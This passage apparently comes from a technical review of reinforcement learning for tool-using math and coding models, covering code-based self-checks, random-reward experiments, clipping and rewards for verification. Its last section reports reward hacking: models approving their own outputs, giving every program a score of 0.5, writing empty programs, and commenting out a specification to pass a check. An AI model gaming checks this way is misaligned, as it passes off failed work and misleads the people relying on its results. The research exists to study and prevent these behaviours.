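Shang and colleagues sampled 64 responses and marked the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each. Many of these tokens came where the reasoning could branch, in phrases such as "But before" and "double-check", as other researchers had found in models that reason in prose. Others came after the interpreter returned a result or an error message, while the model was working out what it meant. Shang and colleagues call these *reflection tokens* and attribute them to training with tools. The code itself mostly had low entropy.

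This analysis does not measure how often the model checked its answers. Every response has a top 20% of tokens, whether or not it contains a check, and the paper does not count how many of the 64 responses contain one. The analysis also does not compare the trained model with the model before reinforcement learning, which would be necessary to support the claim about training. It counts both checks of answers and repairs of code as reflection.

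The paper shows two of the responses. In one, the model wrote a program to count the ways of colouring a 3 × 3 grid with three colours so that neighbouring squares have different colours, as do corners on the same side. The program printed 24. The model reviewed the conditions in prose and considered running the code again "to ensure it wasn't a one-time anomaly". The same program would have printed 24 again even if its logic was wrong. According to the caption, the model ran an alternative program and got the same result, which would make the check a second solution.

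(A count by hand also gives 24. The middle square of each side must take the colour that its two corners lack. If the corners use two colours, there are 6 ways to colour them and 2 choices for the centre. If they use all three, there are 12 ways and 1 choice.)

The other response is both a check and a repair, because the program the model repaired was checking an answer it had already worked out. The model had found that the required exponents were the eight divisors of 100 below 100, and its program crashed while testing whether certain polynomial remainders were zero. The repaired program confirmed all eight and printed their sum, 117. The model then added the eight numbers again in prose.

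Xue and colleagues did count the two behaviours separately in *SimpleTIR*. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to identify reasoning patterns in correct responses from their 32B model and from *ReTool*. Both models often verified their results over several rounds, but the *SimpleTIR* model corrected errors more often than *ReTool* did. Because the sample contained only correct responses, it cannot show whether checking made a correct answer more likely.

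### Hints that propose a check

Some researchers have since changed the rollouts themselves to vary when and why a model uses code. In *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent worked with models that already reasoned at length in prose but did not use code as they reasoned. Their method, DART, finds a point in a rollout where the model has finished a clause and is very uncertain how to continue. It inserts a hint there and opens a code block, so the model has to write a program. One of the six hints begins "I can use Python to check if my approach is correct". DART does not insert these hints during testing.

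The original rollout and the new continuations form a tree, which allows a direct comparison between continuing with code and continuing without it. For each branch, DART calculates the share v of its endings that are correct. The advantage compares this with the share for the whole tree and the share for the parent, which is the text just before the fork together with everything that follows it:

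A = (v − v_tree) + (v − v_parent)

Suppose half of all the endings in a tree are correct, so v_tree is 1/2. At one fork, the original prose continuation leads to a wrong answer and two continuations that run a check lead to the right one, so v_parent is 2/3. Each branch with a check gets (1 − 1/2) + (1 − 2/3) ≈ +0.83, and the prose branch gets (0 − 1/2) + (0 − 2/3) ≈ −1.17. If the prose branch had also reached the right answer, v_parent would be 1, and with the same v_tree each branch with a check would get only +0.5. A check that makes no difference therefore still gets some credit, but less than one that does. GRPO cannot make this distinction because it gives each rollout a single advantage.

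With a 4B model, DART scored 73.5% on AIME 2024 and made 10.7 code calls per problem. With GRPO-style advantages on the same trees, it scored 70.6% and made 6.8 calls. The whole method helped an 8B model less consistently. That model scored higher on both AIME sets when Li and colleagues instead trained it with Lin and Xu's method of favouring early code.

The rStar2-Agent paper does not report how often its models checked their answers, but it prints one example from testing. The problem is to count the ways nine players can choose ice cream if chocolate is more popular than vanilla, vanilla is more popular than strawberry, and each flavour is chosen at least once. The answer is the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. The model found three possible splits and a total of 2,016, which leaves a remainder of 16. It then wrote a program "to verify the calculations", which added the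 same three cases and got 252 + 504 + 1,260 = 2,016.

This check could have caught an arithmetic error but not a missing case or a misread condition. The paper prints the question without the condition on vanilla, presumably by mistake. With that wording the answer would be 506, but the program would still have printed 16.

The model was not rewarded for checking in itself, and the prompt did not mention code. But the hints make it hard to call this behaviour emergent in the stronger sense of being absent from everything the model saw, and the model's wording in testing resembles the hints.

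Li and colleagues also tested START, an earlier method that uses supervised training on correct responses with such hints inserted. After this training, the 4B model made 13.3 calls per problem on AIME 2024, but its score fell from 52.2% to 44.3%. One response included a plan to check the approach with Python, but the program that followed contained only comments, so it checked nothing.

### Delaying the interpreter

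In *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), mostly from the Chinese company Meituan, delay running the model's code. The sandbox holds each block until the model writes a marker requesting execution, then runs all the waiting blocks as one program. The team argues that immediate execution requires every block to be complete, so models tend to leave code until the end, where it often does "redundant verification" or only prints the answer.

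The researchers used GPT-5.5 to classify 768 responses from Qwen3-8B and checked a tenth of its judgements by hand. With delayed execution, redundant checks became much less common and the model used code more for intermediate calculations. However, the prompt for delayed execution was also different, in that it encouraged the model to replace complex calculations with code and told it not to write duplicate code. These instructions alone could have reduced the redundant checks.

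Delayed execution also improved accuracy in most of Wang and colleagues' comparisons. When they trained the 8B model with the *SimpleTIR* method, its average score on six benchmarks was 62.0% with immediate execution and 63.8% with delayed execution. It also ran code more often with delayed execution, an average of 1.28 times per problem instead of 0.66, although less of its code went into redundant checks. Those checks may have contributed little, but any check that confirms a correct answer looks redundant afterwards, and the paper does not report how many checks exposed a mistake.

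## Code written but never run: Qwen2.5-Math under random rewards

Reinforcement learning can make a model write more code even when the reward doesn't depend on what it writes. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the larger of the two models used in *ToRL*, with rewards assigned at random. Afterwards the model solved many more problems and wrote Python in nearly every response, although it had no interpreter to run it. So when a model writes more code during training, or checks its answers with code more often, this may come from a habit it already had.

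### Rewards that carry no information

Shao and colleagues used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and changed only the rule for the reward. The random reward was 1 with a probability of one half and 0 otherwise. A format reward accepted any answer in a box. A majority reward accepted the answer that the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts, and an incorrect reward did the same but only on problems where that answer was wrong. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and after 300 steps it had gained:

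| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Training reached similar final accuracy whether rollouts were randomly rewarded with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only about one problem in each batch of 64 has any rewarded rollout, and all advantages are zero for the other problems.

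Shao and colleagues found that two other families of models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2, gained little from random rewards or got worse. In a similar experiment in *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 32.5% on MATH-500 and ended at 26.8% when trained with random rewards and 38.6% when trained with correct ones.

The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 10.2 points with random rewards and 15.3 with correct ones. On AIME 2025, which came out after all the models in the study, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

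### Predicting what a program would print

Before training, 65.0% of the model's responses to MATH-500 contained Python. Random rewards gradually raised the share to 95.6%, and the other flawed rewards raised it to about 90% within 15 training steps. Shao and colleagues call this use of Python *code reasoning*.

With no interpreter to run the program, the model writes the output itself, as it would any other text. These outputs can be surprisingly accurate. For the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program followed by the output 10.816653826391969, which agrees with √117 to 14 decimal places.

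The model can be wrong about what its code would output. When asked to write 999 in base six, it wrote a program that repeatedly divides by six and keeps the remainders. The method is sound, and an interpreter would have returned 4343, but the model predicted 4323 and gave that as its answer.

Some of these programs look like code-based self-verification. Asked to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, the model worked out (3, π/2) in prose, then wrote Python "to confirm these calculations" and predicted an output of 3.0 and 1.5707963267948966, which is π/2. But the model had already written its answer when it predicted the output, so a mistake in the answer could easily have led to a matching mistake in the output. An interpreter's output depends only on the program, though the program may still test the wrong thing.

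Training usually masks interpreter output so that the reward doesn't affect it. Output that the model predicts is its own text, so it gets the same advantage as the rest of the rollout. If a rewarded response contains a wrongly predicted "True", training therefore makes that prediction more probable.

Code that is never run may still be useful as a check, because writing out the steps can help the model calculate. The most useful check in these examples, though, is in prose. When the question used 998 instead of 999, the model found 4342 and converted it back as 864 + 108 + 24 + 2 = 998. Converting the wrong answer, 4323, in the same way gives 864 + 108 + 12 + 3 = 987, which shows that it is wrong.

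Shao and colleagues collected these responses from the model before reinforcement learning. The model was already writing programs to confirm answers it had reached, so when a model from the same family later does this, the behaviour is not new.

### Did the extra code cause the gain?

Before training, the model was right in 60.9% of its responses with Python and 28.0% of those without. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the latter, but only 28.0% fits the overall score: 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 ≈ 49.4.) If these two rates had stayed the same while the share of responses with Python rose to 95.6%, the model would have scored

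0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 ≈ 59.5%

That is a gain of about 10 points, roughly half of the 21.4. The estimate is rough because the model may have used Python mainly on problems that suited it. Shao and colleagues sorted the problems and got a similar figure. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from prose to code.

They also increased code use directly. Starting every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score to 64.4%. Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" raised code use above 99% within 20 steps and also improved accuracy. The same opening sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so writing code helps only a model that is good at it.

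Code explains only part of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from responses containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. Discouraging repetitive text also improved the model. With no training at all, a prompt of Latin placeholder text raised its score from 49.4% to 68.8%. The model is evidently more capable than its starting score suggests, and some arbitrary changes can bring out that ability.

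### How clipping could favour what is already likely

GRPO compares responses within a group, so if most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, and on average the two effects cancel. Rewarding mostly correct responses therefore doesn't explain why random rewards work.

Shao and colleagues propose that a safeguard in GRPO, called *clipping*, upsets this balance. In their experiment, the model generated 1,024 rollouts at a time and then updated itself eight times on them, 128 rollouts per update. After the first update, it was no longer quite the model that had written the rollouts. GRPO keeps track of the change in each token's probability with a ratio:

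R = probability now / probability when the model wrote the rollout

Clipping limits how far one batch can change a token's probability. With the usual setting of 0.2, a positive advantage stops raising the probability once R exceeds 1.2, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once R is below 0.8. Updates that move R back toward 1 still apply.

If 8 of 16 rollouts receive a random reward, the advantages are +1 and −1. While R is between 0.8 and 1.2, the upward and downward pushes on a token average zero. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes, so the average is −0.5. Below 0.8, it removes the downward pushes, so the average is +0.5. Clipping therefore pulls a token's probability back towards its old value when R leaves this range, even though the rewards are random.

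The pull is lopsided for tokens that were already very likely:

| Probability in the rollout | Pushed up if it falls below | Pushed down if it rises above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

No probability can exceed 1, so the likely token never reaches its upper limit. If chance makes it more likely, clipping does not push it back down, but if chance makes it much less likely, clipping pushes it up again. For the rare token, clipping counters increases after a rise of only 0.004. The limits move with each new batch, so over hundreds of steps the model could increasingly favor what it already tended to write. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B that includes Python, which is correlated with correct answers. The same process would not help a model whose existing tendencies were less useful.

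To test the idea, Shao and colleagues removed clipping, either by switching it off or by making only one update per batch. Code use and accuracy rose together with clipping, but neither rose reliably without it. The runs with clipping switched off varied widely, and some reached high accuracy by chance. The 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* called the mechanism a conjecture, but the abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, presents it as the explanation.

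### Is the effect of clipping large enough?

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, December 2025), by a team unconnected with *R1-Code-Interpreter*, disputed this explanation. The team repeated the training with random rewards and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, roughly the reverse of the earlier result.

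The ratio of 17 does not settle the question, because it compares the sizes of the two effects but not their directions. Under random rewards, the ordinary part points in a different direction each time and largely cancels out, while a bias can accumulate. Random steps of size 17 typically add up to about 17√n after n steps, while steady steps of size 1 add up to n. These totals are equal after 289 steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps, with eight updates in each. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence, since clipping cannot have caused those gains. Small differences in set-up may explain why the two teams' results conflict, given how strongly the prompt affects this model.

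Chen and colleagues argue instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If n of 16 rollouts are correct, an accurate reward gives the correct ones a total credit, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, of

n × (16 − n) / 16

Random rewards reduce the credit for correct answers by this amount on average. The loss is 4 when 8 rollouts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model loses less and its score should fluctuate less. But the average loss equals the entire credit, so correct answers have no net advantage at any level of accuracy. The formula can explain why a strong model's score is steadier, but not why it improves.

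Their experiments also showed gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. The MATH-500 score of a Llama model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of unclipped training with random rewards. The training then became unstable, and the score dropped sharply.

### Memorised test problems

Another explanation is *contamination*, the presence of test problems in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. It completed none of the problems in a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, too late for the model to have seen them.

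Wu and colleagues then trained the model on new, randomly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. They also found that the usual chat formatting lowers the untrained model's score on MATH-500, and that much of the apparent gain from training disappears when the untrained model answers without it. In that comparison, training largely restored a score the model could already reach.

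Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. As it trained on incorrect rewards, it assigned higher probability to the answers to MATH-500 problems but lower probability to the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo did not show this split. The team traced the recall to a few middle layers, and could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening certain neurons there. On LiveMathBench the model improved slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that it had learned to lay out its solutions better.

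Memorisation and code reasoning may overlap, because the model could have memorised solutions that contained Python. Shao and colleagues found that the model kept using code, and was often right, when they changed the numbers in a problem. It therefore does more than recall individual answers. But it stopped using code when they reworded the base-six question as a story about counting objects, which suggests that familiar wording prompts it to write code.

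### Gains on unfamiliar problems

Contamination cannot account for all the gains from random rewards. *Mirage or Method?* includes a set of puzzles called Operation. When these puzzles were truncated, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete the text of any of them exactly. Random rewards still raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the puzzles from 27.2% to 53.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Both models could already solve many of the puzzles given several attempts. On most of the puzzles that were hard for the models, random rewards had little effect or lowered scores.

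A more controlled comparison comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took two saved copies of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from early in mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data. Both copies then trained on exactly the same rollouts with the same random rewards, and the test used newly generated arithmetic problems. The team did this twice, with each copy supplying the rollouts in turn, and made 16 runs of each combination:

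| Source of the rollouts | Average gain, earlier copy | Average gain, later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
| Later copy | +2.9 points | +13.7 points |

The rollouts and rewards were identical, so the difference within each row must come from the model. The results varied widely. One run of the later copy went from 13.5% to 80.0%. Mao and colleagues conclude that mid-training had made abilities accessible to the model before they showed in its accuracy.

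*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, sets out three competing explanations for gains from random rewards and calls the question open. More than one could be right, since clipping could strengthen a habit, memorisation could make that habit raise scores on MATH-500, and a stronger model could have more good habits to strengthen.

### Old habits or new ones?

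In all these explanations, the gain comes from pretraining, because a random reward contains no information about which answers are correct. Shao and colleagues see this as support for the broader view that reinforcement learning at the scale of open research projects brings out existing abilities rather than teaching new ones.

The effects of random rewards cannot establish that correct rewards only strengthen whatever is already common, and some of the same experiments indicate that correct rewards can do more. *Mirage or Method?* reports that Qwen2.5-7B solved 1.5% of the logic puzzles in SynLogic before training, 10.2% after training with random rewards, and 42.6% after training with correct ones. Wu and colleagues found that correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on the generated arithmetic problems above what they regard as the untrained model's ceiling.

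Training can also bring out an ability more easily than a model's output suggests. In the study by Mao and colleagues, two copies of OLMo each solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before training. In their best runs with the same correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. Similarly, two base models that seldom check their answers could differ greatly in how readily they learn to do so.

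### When correct rewards reduce code use

In the general Qwen2.5-7B model, correct rewards push code use down. Shao and colleagues found Python in 92.2% of its responses to MATH-500 before training. It was right in 39.9% of those and in 61.5% of the few without code, so predicting outputs seems to have been a poor method for this model. *Mirage or Method?* gives code use before and after training with each reward:

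| Reward | Code use on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 89.1% |
| Correct | 12.4% |
| Incorrect | 28.1% |
| Random | 94.2% |
| Format | 96.7% |

Random rewards barely changed the model's dominant habit of writing code, while correct rewards nearly eliminated it. Random rewards still raised accuracy from 40.8% to 57.5%, so most of that gain must have come from something other than a switch between code and prose.

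The ZeroTIR experiments trained the same base model with a working interpreter, and under correct rewards the code ratio dipped and then rose to 89%. The prompts and training problems also differed, so the interpreter may not explain the whole difference. But the opposite trends make sense if training with correct rewards favors code when it helps the model answer correctly. Writing code often helps less than reasoning in prose if the model has to guess the program's output, but it can help much more if the program runs.

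### What this means for checks by code

The code ratio doubled in *ToRL*, but part of that increase could be amplification of existing behavior, because *ToRL* started from the Qwen2.5-Math models and random rewards alone can increase their use of Python. A single response in which a trained Qwen2.5-Math model writes a program to confirm its answer could also reflect existing behavior, since the model did that before reinforcement learning.

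Amplification is a weaker explanation for the 7B *ToRL* model's 14-point lead on AIME 2024 over the model trained without an interpreter. Both models were rewarded for correct answers, and an existing habit of writing code cannot by itself provide the results of running it. The opposite trends in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also suggest that the reward had an effect. However, neither result shows that checking increased.

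Clipping would also be a poor explanation for how a rare check becomes common. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping holds down the probability of unlikely tokens. It could strengthen a check that the model is already likely to write once it has reached an answer, but it should not make a check common if the model initially writes it only one time in a hundred.

A random-reward run would help separate these possibilities, and the ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a standard control. Two copies of a model would train with the same prompt, problems, interpreter and call limit, one with correct rewards and the other with random ones. Before and after training, researchers would count the programs that test an existing answer and measure how often a failed test leads to a corrected answer. If checks became equally common in both copies, the increase could be explained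 without the information in the reward. If they became more common only with correct rewards, amplification by the training algorithm alone could not explain the increase.

Each version would need many runs, because results with random rewards vary a lot. A third copy, with correct rewards but no interpreter, would show whether the growth depends on real outputs. Repeating the experiment with OLMo2-7B would be especially useful because that model wrote no Python on MATH-500 before training. Its training data is also public, so researchers could search it for examples of checks.

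## Rewarding the check itself

An outcome reward gives a model no credit for rejecting a wrong answer if it then fails to find the right one. Some researchers have instead rewarded the check itself, usually by comparing its result with whether the answer was actually correct. The model then earns credit for rejecting a wrong answer or accepting a right one, whatever it does next.

### Checks written into worked examples

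An early method used checks written in prose rather than code. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first built worked examples from a model's own attempts at MATH problems. Each example contains up to four attempts, each followed by a check. The checks reject the wrong attempts and accept the last one, which is correct. Examples for problems that the model often got wrong contain more failed attempts. In supervised training, the loss counted the checks and the correct solution but not the wrong attempts, so the model did not learn to imitate its mistakes.

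When Ma and colleagues asked existing models to check answers, the models usually solved the problem again and compared results. The researchers also wanted checks that examined the answer afresh, so they prompted for checks "without re-solving the problem". They call the first kind "problem-solving" verification and the second "confirmative" verification. These correspond roughly to second solutions and candidate tests.

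Ma and colleagues then tried two kinds of reinforcement learning. One gave the whole response 1 if its last answer was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The other scored each step, giving 1 to a correct attempt or a check with a correct verdict, and −1 to any other step. Suppose a model makes a wrong attempt, rejects it, makes another wrong attempt and accepts that one. The first method gives the response −1. The second gives the four steps −1, +1, −1 and −1, so the model is rewarded for its one correct check. They found that scoring each step was especially good at making intermediate steps more accurate, while scoring only the last answer brought more consistent gains in stronger models.

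Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH-500. The paper attributes this rise to the 3,111 worked examples and presents reinforcement learning as a further improvement, so the gain seems to come from imitating checks rather than from rewarding them. Training on the same number of long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger reasoning model, gave 80.2%. The base model also improves easily on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues raised its score by 21.4 points with random rewards alone.

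### Training a model only to judge answers

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model no reward for solving problems. The model's checks are also in prose. (This team did not write *R1-Code-Interpreter* or *Exploration vs Exploitation*.)

At each training step, the model answers a batch of mathematics problems, and a program marks the answers against the known ones. The system discards malformed or overlong answers, along with any problem that the model never got right. It then selects equal numbers of right and wrong answers from the rest, spread over many problems. The model receives a problem with one of these answers and judges whether the answer is correct. It earns a reward if its judgement matches the program's, and GRPO compares several judgements of the same answer.

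Having equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers matters because a model could otherwise score well by giving every answer the same verdict. If 90% of the answers were wrong, a model that rejected everything would be right 90% of the time, compared with half the time on balanced data.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained another copy of each model with a reward only for correct solutions. Both copies trained for 1,000 steps on the same set of problems. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem:

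| Model | Rewarded for | Average accuracy | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Solving | 20.2% | 53.7% | 0.8% | 1,604 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Judging | 21.7% | 54.6% | 1.3% | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Solving | 28.5% | 59.6% | 8.1% | 3,273 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Judging | 29.5% | 65.6% | 6.3% | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Solving | 38.9% | 70.9% | 18.1% | 4,458 |
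| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Judging | 38.4% | 74.7% | 11.7% | 1,152 |

The 7B model trained to judge answers was about as accurate on average as the one trained to solve problems, and used roughly a quarter of the tokens. But it did clearly worse on AIME 2025, and each training step took no less compute, because the model had to generate the answers before it could judge them.

Matching the model trained to solve may also be a low bar, because neither kind of training improved the 1.5B model much in a separate test. With majority voting on MATH-500, the untrained model scored 52.2%, the copy trained to solve 54.2% and the copy trained to judge 55.2%.

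Chen and colleagues think the responses became shorter because the model learned when a check was needed and dropped "fake" checks, which have little effect on the answer. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue the solutions. The model trained to judge recovered more often than the untrained model or the one trained to solve. This supports their explanation, but the model may also have learned to write less from judging, which could take less text than solving.

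The experiment also tested whether training a model to solve problems makes it better at judging solutions. On solutions written by another model, the 1.5B model's judgements were 45.6% accurate before training, 46.0% after training to solve and 62.3% after training to judge. The 7B model's accuracy was 64.5% before training, 68.8% after training to solve and 69.5% after training to judge. Chen and colleagues conclude that models do not judge better when they learn to solve better, but on this test that holds only for the smaller models.

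Alternating between the two rewards gave the 1.5B and 7B models their best averages. Compared with training only to solve problems, it added 2.5 points for the 1.5B model, 0.9 for the 3B model and 1.4 for the 7B model.

### Rewarding tests that run

*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rewards checks that are run as code, but on programming problems rather than mathematics. The model writes a program and then some tests, each with an input and its expected output. An interpreter runs the program on the tests, and the model revises the program if any fail. The loop ends when the program passes or the model reaches a limit on turns.

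A test can be wrong because the model may write the wrong expected output for it. During training, the system therefore runs each test on a program known to be correct. If that program fails a test, the test is invalid, and the system does not use it on the model's own program. The reward for a round of testing is the share of its tests that are valid.

The programs earn rewards too. The first one gets 5 times the share of hidden tests that it passes, and each later program gets only its improvement over the previous one. Suppose the first program passes 40% of the hidden tests, the model writes four tests of which three are valid, and the revised program passes 80%. The turns then receive:

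- first program: 5 × 0.4 = 2
- tests: 3/4 + 2 = 2.75
- revised program: 5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 2

The tests share the credit for the revision that follows them, because a test that exposes a bug makes the revision possible. The first program gets no credit for the tests, because otherwise the model could write a trivial program that was easy to test and collect the reward for testing it. Every turn also receives the reward for the final result, and PPO subtracts the reward that its value network predicted.

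This scheme still leaves some incentive to write easy tests. A single test copied from the problem statement is valid and earns the full 1, even if a faulty program would also pass it, while ten demanding tests with one wrong expected output earn 0.9. Only the credit for the later improvement rewards tests that find bugs.

The share of valid tests rose during training from about 50% to nearly 90%. The effect on the programs was much smaller. These are scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, for versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

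| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None beyond Alibaba's | 26.6% |
| One program per problem, outcome reward | 33.9% |
| Programs and tests in turn, outcome reward | 37.5% |
| Programs and tests in turn, reward for each turn | 38.0% |

Most of the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning came from letting the model test and revise its programs. Rewarding each turn added only half a point, but it also made the tests improve faster and more steadily, and it shortened the responses. With only an outcome reward, the first program became less accurate late in training, perhaps because the model relied on later turns to fix it.

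Jin and colleagues also trained a stronger model, which had already learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. Training allowed three turns, but the model continued to improve when it was given more during testing. Its score was 36.9% after the first turn, 39.5% after the third and 42.4% after the nineteenth, so slightly more than half of the gain came after the third turn. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, *ReVeal*, reports improvement over more than 20 turns.

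The model has no correct program available during evaluation, so it has to rely on its own tests. Even so, revision broke only 0.18% of the programs that were right at first. Some of the later gains may come simply from having more attempts.

### Executable checks for mathematics

*Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (Liu and Xie, October 2026) brought rewards from executed tests to mathematics. Liu and Xie split each problem into sub-questions, and the model writes a Python function for each one that needs computation. After the model finishes, the system runs the functions on private tests. The model does not write these tests or have access to their results, so it is not checking its own work.

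A correct final answer earns 1.5. Passing all the unit tests, which compare a function's output with a known value, earns up to 0.75, and smaller rewards depend on factors such as whether the code runs. If the final answer is wrong, the model gets only a quarter of the credit for code that runs and tests that pass. With these weights, a wrong answer earns at most 1.45, while a correct answer in a valid format earns at least 1.60. The model can therefore learn from partly correct work without earning more for it than for a correct answer.

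The reward also includes 0.75 if the program's output agrees with the answer the model reports. This resembles the comparison in a second solution, and an example that Liu and Xie constructed shows its weakness. The problem is to find the probability that nⁿ + 50 and n + 1 have no common factor, for a random whole number n from 1 to 2023!. If n is even, this requires n + 1 to share no factor with 51. If n is odd, it must share no factor with 49. The correct overall probability is 265/357. A solution that uses 49 in both cases reports 6/7, and its program returns the same value, so it earns the 0.75 although both are wrong. Testing n = 2 exposes the mistake, because 54 and 3 have a common factor of 3 but the faulty function finds none.

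Reinforcement learning raised the final-answer accuracy of a 9B model from 43.25% to 67.50% on 400 problems. The share of solutions that were correct and also passed every test rose from 32.25% to 52.25%. On about 15% of the problems, the trained model gave the right answer but its solution failed at least one test. Liu and Xie did not train a version with a reward for the answer alone, so their results do not show how much the tests contributed to these gains.

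Liao and colleagues compared checks in prose and in code more directly. During training, they gave extra votes to rollouts that passed a verifier's check. Their 1.5B mathematics model gained 5 points on AIME 2024 over plain voting when the verifier ran code, but only 2.5 when it checked in prose. Because the verifier was right only about 73% of the time, giving extra votes worked better than discarding every rollout that didn't pass. The check affects the reward in this method, but the verifier is not rewarded for being accurate.

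Both methods leave open which parts of a solution to check. Zou, Wei and colleagues studied this question without training a model in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (November 2026). Their system splits a finished solution into claims and checks them in order, using Python, the algebra library SymPy and the constraint solver Z3 where exact computation helps. It stops at the first claim that fails and has the model redo the solution from there.

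Some of the claims are that a list of answers is complete, and a candidate test can miss an omission. In the paper's example, a solution lists 2 and −1 as all the real roots of an equation. Both satisfy the equation, so substituting them reveals no error. But one step was to solve x² = 4, and checking whether that step found every root reveals the missing one, −2.

Zou and colleagues tested four models on 170 competition problems. The system raised average accuracy from 42.2% to 63.8%, compared with 50.3% for the best of the other correction methods, which uses feedback in prose. Out of 680 answers, it corrected 152 wrong ones and made 5 right ones wrong. The checks took many tokens, however. With one of the models, the system used about 89,000 per problem, compared with 36,000 for the prose-feedback method.

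### How a model can exploit a reward for checking

The risk is greatest when the model's own verdict is the reward. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a model judge in prose whether its responses followed instructions, such as a limit on length, and rewarded those it approved. The same parameters produced the responses and the judgements, so the model could raise its reward by becoming less strict. Within 400 steps, its score on a test with rule-based marking fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward it gave itself rose. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse" and countered it by also training the model on judgements with known labels and penalising it for approving too often.

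Comparing verdicts with the truth prevents this collapse but not every kind of gaming. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs and to score pairs of them in prose, without running them. A score earned more reward the closer it was to the truth, which was 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The model learned to give every program 0.5, which always earned half of the maximum reward, as much as random guessing would earn on average. Singh and colleagues then gave no reward for scores more than 0.2 from the truth, so a score of 0.5 earned nothing.

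They also found that the model could collapse into writing empty programs, because these are easy to recognise as wrong. To prevent this, they trained the model to judge only pairs with at least one correct program. After these changes, the model's first-attempt accuracy on three programming benchmarks was 2.7 to 8.7 points higher than that of a model trained with the same number of rollouts but rewarded only for its solutions.

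Running the check does not remove the problem either. In one experiment in *ANCORA* (2026), a model training on a mix of mathematics and formally verified programs learned to pass a check by commenting out part of the specification its program had to meet. The researchers closed the loophole by restoring the full specification before each check. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats such exploits as a special case of false acceptance, which can also happen by accident when tests cover too little. In both cases, training reinforces the wrong solution. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how the average reward can then rise while the model gets worse at the intended task.

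Explicit rewards can make checks much more accurate, as the tests in *ReVeal* and the judgements of the 1.5B model show, but their effect on answers is less certain. Adding them to a reward for solutions raised scores by half a point in *ReVeal*, by 0.9 to 2.5 points in the work of Chen and colleagues, and by more in *V1*.

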